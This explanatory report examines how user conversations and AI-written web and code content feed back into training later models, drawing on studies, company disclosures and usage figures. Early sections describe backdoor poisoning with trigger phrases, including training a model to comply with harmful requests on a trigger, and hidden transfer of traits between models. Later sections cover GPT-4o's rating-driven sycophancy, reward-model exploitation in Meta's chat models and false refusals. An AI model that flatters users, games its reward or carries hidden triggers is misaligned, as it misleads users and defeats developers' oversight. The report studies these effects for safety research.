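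When a behavior is tied to a rare trigger, the share of training data that shows it is a poor guide to whether a model will learn it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed in documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and otherwise wrote normally, but 100 were too few for any of them. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

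The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended on the number of bad examples, and increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The researchers got a similar result when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

This is compatible with the pooling result because other data affects the two kinds of behaviour to different degrees. Almost any political conversation can affect how a model answers political questions, so outside data counteracts the influence of a skewed audience. No ordinary document contains the trigger phrase, so nothing in the other 99.99984% of the text trains the model to respond to it differently. α is therefore a reasonable measure for tone, politics or helpfulness. For narrow, conditional conduct,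 the number of examples is a better measure, and a small α gives little protection.

Two hundred and fifty conversations is a tiny number for a large company. At ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025, with 20% opted out, a pattern found in one conversation in ten million would appear 250 times in about 12 days. If the company kept only one conversation in a thousand, chosen without regard to the pattern, collecting 250 examples would take more than 30 years. Heavy selection is therefore a strong defence against accidental patterns of this kind, unless the pattern makes a conversation more likely to be selected. An attacker with many consumer accounts could design conversations to be selected.

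The number 250 shouldn't be taken as a general threshold, because Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and more complex ones may need more examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether a trigger learned in pre-training survives realistic safety training.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

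In the experiments described so far, a reader could find what the model learned from in the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's text that seems unrelated to the trait. In the usual experiment, researchers tell the teacher to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and fine-tune the student on the lists. The student then often names the cat as its favourite animal.

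The original explanation relied on the teacher and student sharing their starting weights. Under suitable conditions, a training step towards the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, then also moves the student towards the teacher in general. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for the signal in the numbers themselves by replacing the teacher's lists with random draws that matched only how often it used each number. This preserved 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia-160M, a very small model, and 5 to 36% in OLMo, a larger model family. Part of the signal is therefore that a teacher with a preference for cats uses some numbers slightly more often than it otherwise would.

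Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. Most experiments use LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison but tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, and found that the effect instead fell steadily as rank rose. With 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time.

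Full training also passed on the trait, but the researchers needed orders of magnitude more data than with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues saw the effect in a fully trained Pythia model too, so it isn't limited to LoRA. Full training on a modest dataset largely avoids the effect, but an AI company with millions of stored responses may have enough data to produce it. Feng and colleagues also found that repeating a small dataset had less effect than adding new examples, so a developer who reuses scarce records would pass on the trait less strongly than one who collects more.

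Experiments by Nief and colleagues suggest another limit. They fine-tuned a model on number lists generated by another model with a preference for wolves. During fine-tuning, a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) described the model as ChatGPT. With the same prompt, the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers about animals. This fell to 13% with no system prompt, not far above the 9% before fine-tuning, and to about 1% with a prompt that called the model Qwen. A trait that a model picked up this way from consumer chats might therefore stay mostly hidden when a business runs the model under its own instructions.

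A new version that starts from a new base model, with freshly trained weights, breaks the link that the original explanation relies on. Tang and colleagues measured what remains. Their table counts the students that showed the trait more strongly than every student in a control group, and how far the probability of naming the animal rose among them:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
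|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer still occurs when the teacher and student have different base models, but it is much weaker and less reliable. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested larger models and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

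*Beyond Owls* (2026) used training data closer to what a chat log contains. Its teacher was a Qwen3.6 model trained to count letters, which it did with 97.6% accuracy. Student models then trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to counting letters. A student with the same base model as the teacher counted letters more accurately than a control student, which scored 26.6%, but far less accurately than the teacher. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control, which scored 9.3%.

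The effect of training on old responses therefore depends on how a company builds its next model. Google based Gemini 3.5 Flash on Gemini 3 Pro, so any Gemini 3 Pro responses in its training data could have passed on traits that no filter would catch. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra as a new model, which should have prevented most of this transfer even if the training data included older models' responses. Companies that train only on prompts avoid most of this transfer with either approach.

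A model built on a new base can still pick up traits that are visible in the responses it is trained on. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues describe, a teacher model with a strong preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary instructions. The researchers filtered out every reference to the subject they could find, yet student models from other families still acquired the preference. Later work found that people and language models could often spot traces of it by reading the answers. Style, recurring mistakes and slanted judgements can all reach a model with new weights in the same way, because they are present in the text it learns from.

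### How far this is from production training

No study here has followed real users through several versions of a model, each trained on their reactions to the previous one. The experiments on real conversations ran for a single round on fixed logs, and the experiments with several rounds involved no people. Jin and colleagues believe that such a loop would bring much larger gains than their fixed data did. Williams and colleagues considered it too costly, and possibly unethical for scenarios like theirs.

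Simulated users are an imperfect substitute for real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two in conversations with the same kinds of model. The real users were less sycophantic than the models, and sycophancy from either the user or the model tended to increase it in the other. The simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from their first reply, and the models became less sycophantic as the simulated users became more so. An experiment with simulated users could therefore miss a mutual increase in sycophancy that real conversations would produce, or find a problem that real users would never cause.

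Most of these models had fewer than 40 billion parameters, and the effects could be stronger or weaker in larger ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that models lost more safety as size increased from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, researchers trained on the stand-in for deployment data last and then tested the model, whereas a company can follow that step with more safety training and weeks of testing. This might remove some of the effects or, as with the booking assistant, leave a subtler version in place.

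None of the experiments trained a model on data from consumer accounts and then tested it on business tasks. In the closest test, Törnberg and colleagues left one area of politics, such as foreign policy, out of the feedback. The two Qwen copies still disagreed on about 40% of questions in that area, but Mistral's political shift carried over consistently only to economic and welfare questions. Consumer feedback could likewise change how a model behaves on business tasks it never trained on, but the size of the effect would have to be measured for each model.

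The experiments also can't show what α is for a commercial model, because researchers choose the mixture themselves. Many fine-tune only on the data under study, so α is 1 for that stage. Companies use deployment data in pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in proportions they don't publish.

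## What happened when companies trained on consumer use

Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta have each described how they trained on consumers' use of a deployed model. Microsoft used prompts from personal Copilot accounts to train coding models, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o, and Meta repeatedly retrained a social chat model on conversations from its apps. All three also used other data. Meta's tests come closest to isolating the effect of the consumer data. Microsoft's records give the clearest account of how a model trained partly on consumer data reached business customers.

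### What GitHub collected and what Microsoft used

In March 2026, Microsoft's code-hosting company, GitHub, announced that from 24 April it would train on interactions from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts unless the user opted out. It would not train on interactions from Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise. Users who had already opted out of letting GitHub collect this data for product improvement stayed opted out.

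Under the policy, GitHub may collect typed prompts, the suggestions a user accepts or edits, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the structure of a repository (a project's files and their history) and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It doesn't train on stored private repositories, but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while someone is working. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, an opt-out also applies to Microsoft and GitHub's other affiliates, but it stops only future collection.

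GitHub excludes interactions with enterprise-owned repositories from training, as well as interactions on business plans. It therefore would not train on a programmer's work on an employer's code in such a repository, even if the programmer used a personal account. Anthropic's and OpenAI's exclusions don't go this far, so the same work in a personal Claude or ChatGPT account would be eligible for training.

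Over the previous year, GitHub had already added Microsoft employees' interactions to its training data. It reported that users then accepted more suggestions in several languages, but gave no figures.

Microsoft has published data summaries for two successive coding models released after the policy took effect. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) and the August summary for version 1.1 describe the consumer data in almost the same words. Both models learned from users' prompts and not from fine-tuning on logged responses. The main difference is in the dates:

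| | MAI-Code-1-Flash | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 2 June 2026 | 11 August 2026 |
| Latest training data | May 2026 | July 2026 |
| Longest possible period of consumer data | About 5 weeks | About 14 weeks |
| Earlier models it depends on | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash |

The first model had no earlier version, so it could not have learned from the public's use of one. The consumers whose prompts helped train it were presumably using Copilot's other models, which include some from Anthropic and OpenAI. People had been using version 1 for up to two months by the time Microsoft finished collecting data for version 1.1, so Microsoft could draw on those conversations. This makes version 1.1 the first model in the series that could complete a deployment loop, although Microsoft doesn't say what share of the prompts came from conversations with version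 1.

Because Copilot uses models from several companies, one company's model can also influence another's. People who get poor answers from Claude on some kind of task will complain, rephrase or stop asking, and Microsoft may then train on the resulting prompts. Microsoft said at launch that it had trained MAI-Code-1-Flash "without distillation from third-party models", meaning that it had not taught the model to imitate their outputs. Leaving logged responses out of the training data is consistent with that statement, since many of them would have come from competitors' models.

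### Which parts of a coding session return

A programmer might ask Copilot to fix a failing test. The agent opens several files, edits one, runs the test and reports success, but the programmer replies that the test still fails on Windows. Under the process Microsoft describes, the programmer's two messages could become starting points for reinforcement learning, in which the new model writes its own attempt. Microsoft filters out the record of tool use, such as opening files and running commands, and doesn't train the new model to copy the old reply. The new model can therefore learn from the problems people bring and how they describe them, but not from how the old agent worked on them.

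Microsoft apparently didn't use data on whether programmers kept the generated code. GitHub's policy would allow it to, but Microsoft says it used "prompts and associated context only". A reward model also needs judgements about which outputs are better, and Microsoft doesn't explain where those came from. If paid reviewers or other models made them, consumers supplied the tasks but not the standard for judging the outputs. This could change in later versions, since the Visual Studio Code team expects the models to improve from usage signals as well.

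Consumer prompts were also only one of many sources of training material. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026), one training phase used about 2 million synthetic tasks, and the final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 150,000 environments (simulated settings in which a model can act and receive a score). Microsoft doesn't say how many consumer prompts it added, so the training weight (α) is unknown. It also tested the model on tasks adapted from Copilot use. If Microsoft used those tests to choose between candidate models, Copilot use affected the final model in a second way, without entering the training data.

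### What the production figures can show

The team behind Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, measured how MAI-Code-1-Flash performed with real programmers between 2 June and 24 July 2026. The team reports other models' results relative to those of MAI-Code-1-Flash. A programmer makes a commit by saving a set of changes to the project's history.

| Model | Code kept after 10 minutes of editing | Code kept at commit | Suggestions accepted | Tokens per turn |
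|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2% | −8% | −10% | −10% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −3% | −8% | −7% | +7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +3% | +3% | +4% | +67% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | +4% | +6% | −6% | +94% |

People chose these models themselves, so some models may have received harder tasks than others. The team therefore ran a second comparison in which Copilot assigned the model. Users assigned MAI-Code-1-Flash were 11% more likely to come back within two days than those assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, and 6% more likely than those assigned GPT-5.4 Mini.

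The second comparison accounts for differences between users, but the models still differ in more than consumer data. MAI-Code-1-Flash has a different base model and different training data from Claude Haiku 4.5, and Microsoft trained it inside the same software that runs Copilot. Any of these differences could explain why programmers kept more of its code. Microsoft has not published a test that isolates the effect of consumer data, which would require training a second copy without the consumer prompts and giving the two copies to similar users.

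Version 1.1 scored 62.9% on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work on the command line, compared with 51.7% for version 1. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the score rose only from 71.6% to 72.6%. Microsoft had more consumer data for version 1.1, but it also taught the model to understand images and changed other parts of its training, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the data. GitHub's experience with employees' data suggests that real interactions helped, but how much they helped is unknown.

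### From consumer accounts to business customers

GitHub (2026) first offered MAI-Code-1-Flash only on individual plans. On 26 June, it opened the model to business customers whose administrators enabled it (GitHub, *MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise*, 2026). A company could therefore keep its own code out of training and still give its staff a model trained partly on consumers' prompts, less than four weeks after the model's release. Microsoft had described the training data as "enterprise-grade" in *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), which can only refer to the data's quality, since some of it came from personal accounts.

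In August, business customers could also use version 1.1, again only if an administrator turned it on (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) set 10 September as the date for retiring version 1 and suggested version 1.1 as the replacement. By November, the default had changed, and business customers with default enablement would receive the new MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash automatically unless an administrator had disabled them (GitHub, 2026).

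Microsoft also built a cybersecurity model on top of MAI-Code-1-Flash, and Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) repeats the statement about Copilot users' prompts. According to the company's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026), it trained another copy of MAI-Code-1-Flash on spreadsheet tasks and put the result into Excel. Prompts from people writing code at home may therefore have had some, probably slight, influence on a model that works on company accounts.

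Whether that influence lasted into version 1.1 depends on how Microsoft built it. Microsoft lists version 1 as a dependency, and GitHub describes version 1.1 as building on it. But in the model card, Microsoft says it started from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of MAI-Thinking-1, taken before the final stages of training. If Microsoft went back to that checkpoint, version 1.1 did not inherit the changes that consumer prompts had made to version 1's weights. Consumers still influenced version 1.1 directly, because Microsoft used their prompts again, possibly including those from April and May.

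Consumer data is harder to trace into MAI Code 2 because GitHub's announcement does not describe the model's training data. *Microsoft lança IA própria para programar e disputa preço com OpenAI* (2026), from the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that Microsoft had revealed a new base model, MAI-Base-2, in October. If Microsoft built MAI Code 2 on that base, consumer influence would have had to enter through new training. Exame also reports that Microsoft adapted MAI Code 2 Flash for its office software, so any such influence could have spread well beyond programmers.

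### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on a different part of the log, users' ratings. The update also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory of past conversations. By early May, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in about a year, each with new post-training.

The resulting model flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

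Some invented scores show how such changes could together weaken the main reward signal. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins 0.90 to 0.82. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins 0.84 to 0.80. Two new signals that each favour flattery could therefore do no visible harm when OpenAI tests them separately, but change the model's behaviour when it combines them.

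OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before launch. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of the tests a model had to pass before launch measured it. The launch process did not yet include research on emotional reliance either. The model did well on the standard tests, and OpenAI gave the favourable user trial more weight than its expert testers' doubts. The trial was a weak check for sycophancy because a model that has learned to win approval tends to do well on a test that measures approval.

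The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's tests and the reaction after launch leave little doubt that the update made the model more flattering, but it is much less certain which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change may have played a part. Memory, for example, made sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account reports OpenAI repeating the training without the rating reward. The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that training on approval can produce this kind of behaviour, so the ratings probably contributed, but it is unknown whether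 they would have been enough by themselves.

In its accounts of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI discusses ChatGPT but not the API, and does not separate consumer from business plans. Businesses that used ChatGPT presumably received the update too, since OpenAI mentions no exception. If the ratings came from consumers, as OpenAI's usual terms suggest, then for a few days consumers' preference for agreeable answers probably affected the answers people got at work.

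The rollback removed the changed weights, but people had already talked to the flattering model and rated its answers for several days. OpenAI does not say whether it kept those conversations and ratings out of later training. A later update would start from a pre-trained model and go through post-training again, so it would not automatically inherit the flattery. The flattery could return, however, if OpenAI reused the responses as examples or the ratings as rewards.

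OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model first. It also planned to use feedback in a way that relied more on long-term user satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that pleases people at first and annoys them later. But in Carlsmith's terms it would also lengthen the incentivized episode, because training would reward a model for effects on users that take weeks to appear.

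### Meta's 15 generations of chat models

Meta has run the kind of loop that academic researchers have mostly had to simulate. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and tested them mainly inside the company. It released the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025.

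After each release, the team filtered logged conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Paid annotators compared responses and rewrote bad ones, and the team trained reward models on their choices. Several candidate models then wrote new responses to users' prompts, and the team kept the highest-scoring response if its score passed a threshold. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's open models, on these responses, safety data and some of Llama's original training examples, then applied reinforcement learning. Finally, the team compared the new version with the current one in a week-long trial, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

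Meta had far more conversations than it could use, which supports the earlier argument that curation limits a large company's training more than supply does.

Seven of the eight public versions increased both breadth of engagement, which is how regularly people used the characters during the week, and depth, which is how much they used them if they used them at all. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Not all of these gains came from training on conversations. Version 9 could make pictures on request, which alone added 1.7% to breadth, and version 10 began to offer them unprompted. Each trial compared a new version only with the one in use at the time, so the trials don't show how the last version would have done against the first.

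Another trial comes much closer to isolating the effect of consumer data. The team used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. People used the first copy more, with depth 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher. A change in consumers' prompts was therefore enough to change how people used the resulting model.

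This result is relevant to Microsoft, which also trained on prompts without copying the logged responses. It also gives a company a reason to keep the loop running, perhaps even if it already has a large store of old chats, because fresh conversations were more useful than old ones. The reward models went out of date too. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons, but on only 56 to 58% of those in the next three batches, where guessing would score 50%.

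Consumers' prompts were only one influence on the direction of training. Annotators' preferences supplied the main reward, and some of the conversations they judged came from staff and contractors. Consumers had more influence over the final choices, because Meta used engagement trials to judge new models and changes to the training method. It switched reinforcement learning algorithms after the new one raised breadth by 1.5% in a trial. This selection process is an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied, with people's continued use as the score.

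### When the feedback misled Meta

Version 12 was the exception to the run of gains, as breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Before release, the reward model for user traffic had scored version 12's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. The reward model for internal traffic had done so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the user-traffic reward model instead of improving conversations. They then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%, and the next three versions did better.

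The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. These predictions helped it choose fine-tuning examples, but it kept them out of reinforcement learning because they were too easy to exploit. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up as they said goodbye, when flattery is common. Nie and colleagues linked this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. The finding makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, although it comes from a different product and does not test GPT-4o.

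Emoji use had risen sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team suspected that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. To test this, the team deleted all emojis before the reward model scored a response, so that adding them could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The new model picked up the style from the earlier turns included in its prompts.

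Training only on prompts therefore does less to keep an old model's habits out of a new one if the prompts include the old model's replies. In the worked example about praise, little of the old version's habit returned when the company used only users' prompts. More of it could return if the company used whole conversations as prompts, even though nobody trained the new model to copy the old replies. Microsoft's "associated context" may carry habits between coding models too, if it includes earlier replies. A developer can reduce the effect by cleaning the conversation history before training, as Meta began to do with its prompts.

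Some habits lasted for more than one version, but Meta reversed those it measured. Emoji use fell in versions 13 to 15 after the team changed its instructions to annotators and the mix of training data. The team also cut stock phrases such as "OMG" by 60%. Over the whole project, false refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request, fell from more than 20% to under 5% on user traffic. Someone had to notice each problem before the team could correct it, and Meta measured success mainly by how much people used the characters, not by whether they benefited.

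Nie and colleagues do not describe any business use of these models, so the case offers no direct evidence that the changes reached business customers. It does suggest that if a company served the same model to consumers and businesses, the businesses might get a worse assistant for work such as coding. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model Meta used as a baseline. On MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0% for the baseline. These losses came from training the model to be pleasant to talk to. They appeared before the public launch, so large-scale consumer traffic did not cause them.

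## How business use still reaches later models

Microsoft's coding models show how consumers' conversations can affect a model that businesses use. Business use can also affect later models, even though AI companies exclude business conversations from training by default. A business can agree to share its conversations, publish what a model wrote for it, or use an application whose maker trains its own model. It can also complain to the AI company, which may act on the complaint.

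### Exceptions in the business terms

Anthropic and OpenAI both let business customers contribute to training. Anthropic accepts feedback on its commercial products, and its *About the Development Partner Program* describes a scheme for organisations that use Claude Code. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes three options for API customers, all off by default.

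| Exception | What the company receives | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: feedback buttons | The whole conversation and its settings, kept for up to five years | Any user, unless an owner of the organisation's plan has turned ratings off |
| Anthropic: Development Partner Program | Inputs and outputs of Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's own API, kept for up to two years | An authorised administrator, for every member |
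| OpenAI: feedback from the Playground, a page for trying out models | The conversation up to the rated response, including files | An owner turns the option on, then each member chooses what to send |
| OpenAI: evaluation and fine-tuning data | The tests and training examples that a customer has prepared | An owner, for all projects or selected ones |
| OpenAI: API inputs and outputs | All traffic on the chosen projects | An owner; Enterprise customers cannot take part |

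An employee can use the feedback buttons to send Anthropic an entire conversation about their employer's business. Anthropic removes IDs and content from connected services, as it does for consumer chats. These conversations are presumably a tiny fraction of business use, but each includes the user's rating. If an AI company handled ten million business conversations a day and users rated one in a thousand, it would collect 10,000 rated conversations daily, enough for a training run on the scale of the published experiments.

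Ratings can't bring much unattended work into training, because nobody is there to rate it. The Development Partner Program might, since it covers every Claude Code session that a participating organisation runs through Anthropic's API. Anthropic tells members when their organisation joins, but they cannot opt out individually. Leaving the programme stops new sharing, though Anthropic keeps earlier sessions for up to two years. The help page limits sharing to Claude Code, but Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to train on any data a participating customer submits to its services.

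Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered customers incentives to share data. In 2025, Anthropic gave participants a discount of $0.90 per million standard input tokens until the end of July. OpenAI gives eligible organisations free tokens on the traffic they share, up to a million a day on its larger models and ten million on its smaller ones, or a quarter of that in the lower usage tiers. OpenAI's API was handling about 21.6 trillion tokens a day earlier in 2026, so supplying 1% of that would take roughly 20,000 organisations, each sharing a full daily allowance of 11 million tokens.

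Organisations can share more than the free allowance, and neither company says how many have opted in. The offer probably appeals most to small developers, for whom 11 million tokens is a real saving, so the shared traffic may come more from start-ups' prototypes than from banks' internal systems. It can also include text from people who never saw the setting. If the maker of a recipe app opts in, it also shares what the app's users write, and OpenAI relies on the maker's assurance that it has the necessary permissions.

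Anthropic trains models for its safeguards team on consumer chats flagged for safety, and may also use those chats for safety research, under the 2026 wording quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*. Anthropic's help page on training with commercial data lists exceptions for feedback and voluntary sharing, but none for flagged chats.

A classifier trained on flagged chats to recognise harmful requests could indirectly affect later versions of Claude if Anthropic used it to filter training data or score responses. Its influence would be much narrower than that of training Claude on the chats themselves, because the classifier passes on only a judgement about what is harmful.

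### Model-written pages on the web

A roofing contractor might use a model on a business plan to write a page about gutter repairs for its website. The AI company leaves the conversation out of training, but a crawler can later collect the published page. The next model may then be trained on the old model's words without the contractor's prompt. The published text has also been selected, since the contractor presumably discarded drafts that sounded wrong.

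Text written by one version of a model can be published online in time to be crawled for the next. OpenAI's API lists a version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March 2026, and the company's crawl for GPT-6 Astra continued until about May. Anthropic crawled the web for Claude Opus 5 until July 2026, the month it released the model. Both companies also used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI reports filtering web data for quality and safety, but neither company mentions in its summary removing pages that a model wrote.

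In the largest measurement so far, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited, and that the share was growing by around eight percentage points a year. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses but about 6% on .gov and .edu. Nearly four-fifths of the growth since December 2021 came from the least-linked parts of the web, largely small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

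These estimates depend heavily on correcting the detectors' mistakes. The main detector, Open Pangram, is a language model trained to recognise AI writing. In tests on material it had not trained on, it caught about 73% of fully AI-written English texts but only 36% of those in other languages. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, when AI writing was rare. Visokay and colleagues used those pages to estimate false alarms and added a second detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models. They used Binoculars only on pages with some English, because it performed poorly in other languages.

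The estimate that 20.2% of bilingual pages contain AI text is the least secure result, because the detector's false-alarm rate on those pages was higher than 20.2%. The correction for false alarms could be wrong if bilingual websites have changed since 2022 in ways that affect the detector. English-only pages have far fewer false alarms, and the estimate for them is 32.8%.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same detector and found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, but they did not correct for AI pages the detector missed. If it caught 73% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, their 10% would imply a true share of about 13%, so missed pages would explain only a small part of the difference between the two studies. Visokay and colleagues also set the detector's cut-off differently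 and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, but it is unclear how much either choice matters.

A page's age matters too, because many web pages predate chatbots. Among the pages that Bestvater and colleagues could date to after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, and they may not be typical. The centre also ran about 62,000 pages through a commercial detector from the developer of the open one, and the two agreed in 96% of cases. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because most pages are easy to classify and detectors from one developer may make the same mistakes. Search Engine Journal reports a higher estimate from the marketing firm Graphite, which classed 49.9% of new English-language articles in early 2026 as mainly AI-generated.

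None of these studies distinguish pages written with a business plan from pages written with a free account. A shop owner may well write the shop's website with free ChatGPT. The figures measure all published AI text, and the share that comes from business use is unknown. Much of the text on a given page may also come from a competitor's model.

For the deployment loop, published text weakens the pull of outside data. The worked example about praise assumed that this data stayed fixed. Suppose instead that a fraction w of it comes from the previous version. The trait then settles at

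x = b + αg/[(1 − α)(1 − w)]

and a fraction α + (1 − α)w of any one-off disturbance passes to the next version. With α = 0.2 and b = g = 0.10, raising w from 0 to 0.24 moves the settled level from 0.125 to 0.133. The share of a disturbance left after three versions rises from 0.8% to 6%. Even a company that trained on no conversations at all, so that α = 0, would pass on 24% of a disturbance each time.

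But w = 0.24 is almost certainly too high for any single model. It would require all of the outside data to be current web pages, and all the AI text on those pages to come from the previous version. At w = 0.05, the trait settles at 0.126, barely above the original level. Web text probably transmits little from one of a company's models to the next, but no privacy setting can prevent it, and it also lets different companies' models influence one another.

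### Agent-written public code

A public code repository can reveal more of a business conversation than a web page. When a programmer assigns an agent a task on GitHub, the request often appears as an issue, the agent's work as a pull request (a proposed set of changes) and colleagues' reactions as review comments. A crawler that collects all three gets a prompt, a response and user feedback, even if the agent ran under business terms.

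Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 established GitHub projects for coding agents' configuration files, commit signatures, branch names and labels. They estimate that 22 to 29% of the projects had used an agent by February 2026. The lower figure covers projects with these visible traces, and the upper one adds a rough allowance for hidden use. In samples they checked by hand, about 2% of the flagged commits and fewer than 1% of the flagged pull requests were clear false positives.

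Companies account for some of this code. Robbes and colleagues found agents' configuration files, or instructions to ignore them, in 17% of projects from the 20 organisations with the most projects in their sample, compared with 12% of all projects. The figure was 26% for Microsoft and 10% for Google. These figures don't isolate business use either, because the organisations include non-commercial groups such as Mozilla and Rust, and volunteers on personal accounts can contribute to a company's project.

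A project counts as an adopter after a single trace, so adoption is a poor measure of how much of a project's code an agent wrote. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures that more directly. In the second quarter of 2026, 16.8% of pull requests submitted to 1,152 repositories had traces of AI use, up from 10.3% the quarter before. Pull requests with such traces contained 20.6% of the lines of code that projects accepted. The method cannot detect help from chatbots or in-editor suggestions.

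The share is lower in code that many other programs depend on. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 such repositories and reports that the share of commits whose authors declared using AI rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. These figures exclude undeclared use, but if AI developers favour well-known projects when they assemble training data, the lower share may be the better guide to how much of that data was written with AI.

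The number of AI agent commits a search finds can depend heavily on the signal it uses. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in a snapshot from October 2025. Searching for the agent's own account, a common method, would have found 3.3% of them. The rest were identified by text in the commit messages. The total is a minimum, because programmers can turn off the agent's signature or commit its work under their own names.

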